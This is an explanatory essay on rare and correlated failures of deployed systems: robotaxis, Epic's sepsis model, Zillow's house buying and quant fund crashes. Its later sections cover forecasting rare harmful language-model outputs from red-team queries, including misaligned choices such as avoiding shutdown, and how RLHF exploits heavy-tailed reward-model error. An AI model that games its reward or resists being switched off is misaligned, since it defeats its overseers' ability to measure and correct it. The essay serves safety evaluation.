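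In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check of robotaxi crash rates. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped underside, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the data comparable, IIHS researchers went through 736 robotaxi reports from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that the police would have heard about only 22% of the crashes if a human had been driving. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from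 about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Some critics attribute the advantage to the comparison group, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested a similar explanation. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

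These results apply only to some kinds of driving. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human benchmarks in an earlier version of Waymo's analysis are for surface streets, which exclude freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how the cars deal with construction sites. The results also differ between cities, so an average over five cities is only a rough guide to results in another. The IIHS found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

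The results also don't cover other companies. Only Waymo gave the IIHS its mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around this by comparing the percentage of each group's crashes that fall into each type. This can show what a driverless system is relatively bad at, but not whether it is safe, because the percentages would stay the same if every type of crash became ten times as frequent.

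### What the record can say about deaths

At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died if humans had driven Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona newspaper's account of the NHTSA reports, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit them and drove away. Waymo's car seems to have had little to do with causing this death, but a fair comparison has to include it because the injury comparisons and the human death rate both count crashes regardless of fault. The upper bound on Waymo's death rate is then about 1.75 per 100 million miles, and any further death would raise it. With no deaths, the rule of three would have given a bound of about 1.1, slightly below the human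 rate.

The deaths alone therefore can't show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in this respect. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The reduction in serious injuries is much better evidence. Most fatal crashes are more severe versions of crashes that cause serious injuries, so a fleet with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes probably also causes fewer deaths. This inference extrapolates from moderate harm to extreme harm, and it has the same weakness as such extrapolation in extreme value theory. It could fail if driverless cars had a rare fault that seldom causes minor crashes but kills people when it occurs. Nothing in the record suggests such a fault, and on present evidence it is more reasonable to expect fewer deaths than more.

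### The San Francisco blackout

None of these comparisons count a car that stops at an intersection and waits, because it has not crashed. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars.

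*CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) quotes text messages from that evening, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained. At 4 p.m. Waymo told reporters that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the mayor was still sending locations of stranded cars after that, and the chief executive didn't write that all of them were clear until 8:24 p.m.

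Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's own explanation of what happened during the blackout. The company said its software was already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a human in a remote office to confirm, a process Waymo set up early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that the answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The two California agencies that license robotaxis said they were looking into the incident.

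An example with invented numbers shows how such a system can jam. Suppose 15 remote workers each answer one request a minute, and each of 800 cars normally asks for help once every two hours. The workers then get about 7 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving, which would make 40 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The workers can still release only 15 cars a minute, so the queue grows until about 300 cars are moving and 500 are waiting. Each request then takes more than half an hour. Testing one car at a time, even at thousands of dark traffic signals, would not have revealed this problem.

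### Why a fleet's miles are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and miles that a fleet drives through the same blackout are not independent. For a fault that only a citywide blackout can trigger, the number of trials is the number of blackouts. If a fleet has had no failures in three blackouts, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63% for the probability of failure in the next one, however many cars were on the road. Lowering the bound below 10% would require 29 blackouts without a failure.

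Koopman, Kane and Black had warned of this in 2019. They listed conditions that affect many cars at once, including floods, wildfires, Halloween costumes, the change to daylight saving time, and coordinated attacks on a security flaw. Because all the cars run the same software, a condition that triggers a fault in one is likely to trigger it in the others. Hundreds of cars may therefore encounter a new fault before anyone has written a fix, which undermines the hope of fixing it after the first small accident.

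Average failure rates don't show whether cars fail independently or together. Suppose a fleet has 2,500 cars, and each gets stuck on one day in a thousand. If the cars get stuck independently, two or three block a street on a typical day, and more than ten almost never do. If they all get stuck on the same day, once in a thousand days, the average per car and per mile is the same, but the city has 2,500 stranded cars at once. The loss from one event then grows with the size of the fleet, so expansion can produce losses much larger than any on record, even if the software stays as reliable as before. Such an event may also happen when ambulances and fire engines are most needed.

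Similar events have followed. During holiday gridlock in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. The shared condition this time was the traffic, which kept many cars from reaching a charger. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water.

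Waymo handled the flood better than the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an incident registry entry, notes that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. Fewer cars on the road limit the damage from a shared failure, whatever its cause. But while a storm gives a day or more of warning, a substation fire leaves no time to reduce the fleet.

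### The curse of rarity

Waiting for rare events on the road is slow and dangerous, so developers would like to produce them artificially. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events is a separate problem from the long tail of cases, because even a single type of dangerous event would be rare enough to make testing and training inefficient.

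Rare failures are hard to measure by test driving because the random error is large relative to their rate. If an event has probability p per mile, the relative standard error of its estimated rate after n miles is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. An event a hundred times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many miles to measure with the same precision. The billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation come from this formula.

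Training has a similar problem. If one moment of driving in a million is dangerous and a network learns from batches of 1,000 moments, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no dangerous moment, so the network can't learn directly from them how to handle one. A batch that does contain one may change the network's weights sharply to fit that single example. Collecting more ordinary driving data adds dangerous moments only at the same rate.

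A simulator can make rare failures frequent through importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that raises the probability of dangerous behaviour and then gives each resulting crash a smaller weight. If a crash has a probability of one in a million per trip, a simulator might raise it to one in a hundred and count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Ten thousand simulated trips then give about 100 crashes and an estimate that is correct on average, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary driving would take 100 million trips to reach the same precision.

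The weights are correct only if the simulator's designers know how often the dangerous behaviour occurs on real roads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that models fitted to real traffic often fail to reproduce real collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour badly. They propose modelling the variation in drivers' behaviour with a power law that has one or two parameters. The power law may well describe the rare behaviour they recorded better than earlier models did, but its predictions for unrecorded behaviour still depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

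Simulators can also leave out the part of the car that fails. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulation generates traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios, so it can produce dangerous situations that no engineer had listed. This partly answers Koopman's complaint that simulation only tests what people have thought of. But the researchers gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of every traffic light, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by cameras failing to recognise a pedestrian. Koopman considers perception the hardest part of a driverless car to validate.

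Simulation is most useful for repeating known situations. After each software update, a company can rerun thousands of recorded near misses overnight, which provides part of the evidence that miles driven before the update still count. It can also simulate a blackout across an entire fleet, if the simulation includes the remote workers and their queue. After the December outage, Koopman told reporters that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. Simulations and drills would have to supply nearly all of that proof, because a city has too few large earthquakes for road miles to help.

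## Case reports: deployed models after conditions changed

Waymo's mileage is public, which is unusual. For most deployed models, nobody publishes how often people use them or how often they are right, so outsiders learn of a failure from a hospital's study, a company's accounts or a fund manager's letter to investors. Such case reports can establish that a failure happened and suggest how it may have happened, but they can't show how common such failures are, because people rarely report on models that keep working. They also seldom show which cause was decisive. Sun and colleagues could test one cause by training a second FourCastNet that differed only in the storms in its training data, but a property company can't rerun 2021 with a calmer housing market. The people who explain a failure also often have a reason to prefer one explanation.

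### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had fitted the model to data from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

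Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

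The model seems to have failed on unfamiliar patients, though two other problems could produce the same gap. One is a difference in the labels, which record who had sepsis and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

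Changing the definition of sepsis can greatly change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of Epic's model at a Massachusetts hospital group. The same scores for the same patients gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions. This 0.09 range is more than half of the smallest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Even an agreed definition may set the wrong target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, so a model that predicted this onset time perfectly could still be too late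 to help.

The other problem is late alerts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020 and changed only which prediction scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
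| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so the alerts in the last row were no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and the model took antibiotics into account. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by the trade publication Becker's that the team suspected some of the model's data encode the clinicians' own suspicions. Some of the last drop may simply be because a patient's record is short so early in a stay. Epic replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

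In Kamran and colleagues' first row, which includes late scores, the model did as well at Michigan as Epic had claimed it did elsewhere. Population shift is therefore probably not the main reason for its poor result at Michigan.

Differences between hospitals' patients do affect the model's performance. The first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from more than 900,000 patients, found an AUC of 0.65, and estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results was not due to chance. Some of that variation comes from differences in method. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong,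 Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it applied one definition and one method at four health systems, and the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The researchers mainly studied the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. On the same 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Two of the researchers had also worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes the favourable result more credible. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from that adjustment.

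Part of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from including patients whose risk is easier to predict. The new study includes people who visited an emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The comparison of the two versions on the same visits avoids this problem.

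Hospitals still need to check the second version locally. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases. Even with the right setting, 74% to 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy over time, but they followed the model for less than six months. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

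### The pandemic and Zillow's house purchases

The hospital stays in the 2021 sepsis study all predate COVID-19, so the pandemic can't explain its result. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT in which a sepsis algorithm lost much of its predictive value. The article attributes this decline to changes in who came to hospital during the pandemic, but its account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence. The financial accounts of Zillow, an American property website, show the cost of errors made in the pandemic housing market.

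Zillow Offers, a subsidiary of Zillow, bought houses, repaired them and resold them, so it had to forecast what each house would sell for some months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow Offers had lost more than $380 million in the third quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

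Zillow's loss on each home was not extraordinary. It lost about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, according to The Real Deal (2022). That was roughly 6% of the average price of $400,000 at which it was offering about 7,000 homes to investors, based on the $2.8 billion total reported by The Inquirer. But Zillow held more than 9,800 homes. If its errors had been independent, with a standard deviation of 6% per home, they would have mostly cancelled out, leaving an average error of around 0.06%. A market-wide error of 6% affects every home in the same direction, and on 9,800 homes it costs about $235 million.

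The housing market of 2021 was well outside the usual range. House prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August, the largest annual rise in the history of the main national index (Carlson, 2021, *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*). That can't explain the loss by itself, because Zillow would have made money on homes it already owned if its model had underestimated the rise. A buyer is hurt more when growth slows just after a large round of purchases. Fortune (2021) describes such a slowdown. In May, sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the year before, but by September they were 23% lower.

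Sellers may have added to the loss by accepting only the generous offers. Suppose a model's valuations are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know what their homes are worth and sell only when the offer is higher, the company overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. Testing the model on all homes would reveal no bias. No direct evidence shows how large this effect was at Zillow. The effect is also present in calm markets, so it can't by itself explain a sudden loss in one quarter. It would get worse, however, if owners noticed the slowdown before the model's valuations reflected it.

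Managers, not the algorithm, decided how many homes to buy and how much margin to leave for error. With 1,000 homes, the same average loss would have cost $25 million. In a statement that Bisnow, a property news site, quotes at greater length, Barton acknowledged this by giving the volatility that further expansion would bring as a reason for closing. Two weeks before that statement, Zillow had paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of workers to repair the houses. That explanation may also have been partly true, because slow repairs lengthen the time between the forecast and the sale.

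The algorithm's failure is therefore only part of the explanation. The forecasts were wrong by the company's own account, but the decision to buy so many homes based on them made the error expensive. In its filings for 2021, Zillow Group still listed the sale of its remaining homes among its risks. By February 2022 it had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of them. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022) gives the company's net loss for the year as $528 million and reports that losses on the homes in the last quarter were smaller than Zillow had forecast.

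### August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to choose trades. Many of them buy shares that the model rates as cheap and sell short those it rates as expensive, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. When the whole market rises or falls, the gains and losses on the two sets of shares roughly cancel out. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of these funds had their largest losses yet.

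Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that the managers of one or more large portfolios had to close positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Their sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares that similar funds had sold short. Those funds lost money on both sets of positions, and some then had to sell too.

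Borrowing makes losses spread quickly. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money and $8 billion of positions. If the positions lose 3%, the fund loses $240 million, or 24% of its capital. Its remaining $760 million supports only $6.08 billion of positions at the same ratio, so it has to sell about $1.7 billion. Those sales lower prices for other funds that hold the same assets.

Khandani and Lo inferred this from hedge-fund returns and a simulated trading strategy, and they call it a hypothesis. In a follow-up using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) find a small wave of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also report that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their money starting on 8 August, which would have made each sale move prices further. These times also come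 from simulations. Still, losses concentrated in a few hours and in similar portfolios fit forced selling better than a series of unrelated bad forecasts.

On this account, the models may have identified cheap shares correctly but underestimated the risk, because data from years when few funds held the same positions contain no example of many funds exiting them at once. The shared positions linked risks that had been separate, as a blackout does for a robotaxi fleet.

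Rising correlation can have a large effect on a risk estimate. Suppose an investor spreads money equally over ten strategies, and the return on each has a standard deviation of 5%. If the strategies are independent, the portfolio's standard deviation is 1.6%. If the correlation between them rises to 0.8 in a crisis, it is 4.5%. A 9% loss is then about a two-sigma event, but it is nearly a six-sigma event under the investor's old model, which assumed independence.

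### The 25-standard-deviation claim

That August, the investment bank Goldman Sachs announced that one of its largest quantitative funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. Its finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how often large daily losses would occur if they followed a normal distribution. With 250 trading days a year, a five-sigma loss would be expected about once in 14,000 years, and a seven-sigma loss once in 3 billion years. The expected wait for an eight-sigma loss is longer than the age of the universe, and for a 25-sigma loss it is about 10^135 years.

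Bad luck cannot plausibly explain such a figure, so it counts as evidence against the model that produced it. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb uses Bayes' rule to make this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event. A normal distribution gives a ten-sigma loss a probability of about 8 × 10^(−24) a day. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed alternative with α = 3, gives it about 2 × 10^(−4), or once in 19 years, which makes the loss almost 3 × 10^19 times as probable. After such a loss, someone who had given the alternative one chance in a billion should give the normal distribution less than one chance in 20 billion.

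Under the same t-distribution, a 25-sigma loss happens about once in 300 years, so fat tails can explain one such day. Dowd and colleagues are wrong to dismiss them as an excuse on the grounds that even a probability 10^100 times higher than under a normal distribution would make no practical difference. They are right, though, that fat tails don't explain the run of consecutive losses Viniar described. If days are independent, even two such losses in a row would occur only about once in 20 million years. Several in a row suggest that conditions had changed, as in Khandani and Lo's account.

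A sigma count also depends on the period used to estimate the standard deviation. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022 and gets a standard deviation of 1.187%. By that measure, the fall of 22.6% on 19 October 1987 was a 19-sigma event. If the true standard deviation is ten times the estimate, a reported 25-sigma loss is a 2.5-sigma loss, which happens about once in eight months. We can't tell from the sigma count alone whether the model had the wrong shape of distribution, the wrong width, or wrongly assumed that neither would change.

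### Crowded trades since 2024

Similar episodes have followed, most of them milder, but one of the more severe occurred in China in early 2024. In the two weeks to 8 February, leading quantitative funds that aim to beat an index of medium-sized companies fell behind it by an average of 12 percentage points, according to Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*. Many had added shares in smaller companies, which had been doing better than the index. When those shares fell, investors withdrew money and funds that had borrowed money had to sell, which lowered prices further. State-backed funds then began buying, and regulators restricted some kinds of selling. The funds' models had learned from data without such interventions, so the case combines forced selling with a change in market rules, and nobody has separated their effects.

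Momentum funds extrapolate by design, buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen. One momentum strategy for shares lost 21% in the four weeks to 10 March 2025, as American tariff threats reversed many trends, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hedge-fund momentum bets crater all at once in volatile markets* (2025). A manager at Transtrend, a fund where one strategy lost 10% in February, said it had lost on bets on both rising and falling commodity prices, and that spreading money across markets had not always protected it.

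The closest recent parallel to 2007 is from October 2025. Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses* reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that quantitative funds lost about 1.8% in the month's first four trading days, both on shares they owned and on shares they had sold short, while the main American indexes reached record highs. With the market rising and no bad economic news, the most likely cause is that funds were leaving the same positions. In July 2026, Goldman estimated that such funds had lost a quarter of that year's gains within weeks, as their return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8%, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026).

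In both cases the funds were still well ahead for the year, so crowding often causes much smaller losses than it did in August 2007. However, these figures are a bank's estimates of group averages, which don't show whether any single fund lost everything.

Funds can suffer this kind of loss without sharing algorithms. *Marktchaos* (cash.ch, 2026) describes how hedge-fund strategies that were supposed to be independent lost money together in October 2026. Many of the worst-hit funds relied on human judgement. *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a research firm's finding that the ten largest multi-strategy funds had large and growing overlaps in their holdings. A fund can test its own model thoroughly and still miss this danger, because the danger depends on what other funds own.

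## Tests before release: rare failures of language models and agents

Developers of language models try to find dangerous failures before release by sending a model test queries and checking its answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day.

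Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries produces at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. A billion queries would produce 1,000 on average. By the rule of three, a test of 10,000 queries with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous answers per billion queries. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million queries without a failure, and somebody would have to check all the answers.

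### Elicitation probabilities

A language model normally chooses its words at random from probabilities it calculates, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. A test that draws one answer per query shows only whether that answer was acceptable. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by drawing many answers or, for one exact wording of the answer, calculate it from the model's word probabilities. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion would both almost certainly pass a single-answer test, but the first is much closer to failing.

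The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries from a much smaller test. The researchers first convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then assume that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the case γ = 0 in extreme value theory. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

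ln S(ψ) = b − aψ

The constants a and b come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives (ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p falls as a power of n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again, to 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, and the most dangerous in a million about 6.5%.

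The total risk can also be high when no single query is likely to produce a dangerous answer. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and forecast the results for larger sets, which represented deployment. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

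| Forecast | Typical error with the ten highest scores | Typical error with all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The simpler method also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The comparison supports fitting the tail separately from the bulk of the data, as is done in extreme value theory.

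Jones and colleagues report a typical error of a factor of 50, but also that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors must concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Mistaking a probability of 10⁻¹² for 10⁻⁸ matters little when testing whether any single query reliably breaks the model.

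Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for useful information anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as avoiding being switched off, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. When no instructions in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, against 18 for the simpler method. This advantage is much smaller than the one in the table. Multiple-choice answers also may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

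### From a thousand queries to a billion

The forecasts covered deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues say that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. This seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and a slope fitted to ten scores has a standard error of about a third even if the tail is exactly exponential. In the worked example, the highest elicitation probability should pass 50% after about 2.4 billion queries. If the slope is off by one standard error, this happens after 70 million queries or after 2 trillion, so a developer could expect the failure within hours of release or not for years.

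The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries a model receives after release. This was true in the chemical and biological experiments because a single prompt generated all the queries for a substance. Real attackers change their queries after seeing what fails, and ordinary users apply a more capable model to new tasks. The experiments did not test either shift. The paper suggests drawing test queries from past usage and continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release, so that the forecast can be updated as usage changes.

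Testers can instead search for failures directly, by optimising the wording of a query or retraining the model until one appears. This doesn't depend on a sample of typical queries, but it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss common ones if the search covers the wrong kinds of input. Jones and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary.

### When training seeks out the errors

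The rare outputs discussed so far arise by chance during sampling, but training can make such outputs common if it rewards them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training changes the first model to raise the predicted reward. The reward model is never perfect, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the predicted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

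Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, in the hope of staying within the reward model's valid regime. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of response x under the original model and P(x) its probability after training. Training then maximises the average reward minus β·D, with a constant β that sets the strength of the penalty.

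If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can gain a lot of reward with almost no penalty. Suppose the errors for the original model's responses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If training raises the frequency of such responses to 1%, the average reward rises by about 20, because errors above 1,000 average 2,000. The KL divergence is only 0.08. If training instead favors responses with errors above a million, one response in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.00015. In both cases the gain comes entirely from error, so the average quality of the responses hardly changes.

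This doesn't work with a light tail. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the smallest KL divergence that can raise their average by 20 is about 17, more than 100,000 times as much. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more frequent the extreme responses have become. That logarithm grows far more slowly than the reward for a power law, but about as fast for an exponential tail, where a limit on the divergence therefore also limits the reward that errors can contribute.

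Kwa and colleagues prove the failure for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality is unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises average quality without limit. Simply selecting high-reward responses has a similar effect. If quality and error are normal with equal variance, about half of an unusually high reward comes from quality. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extremely high reward almost always comes from a huge error, and the response is only of average quality.

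The proof for heavy tails shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. It might instead raise the reward, the divergence and quality together. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that the bad outcome is likely if developers hold the divergence near a fixed target, as some do. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can also create a new error. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

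### The tails of two reward models

To test whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the chat responses. Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

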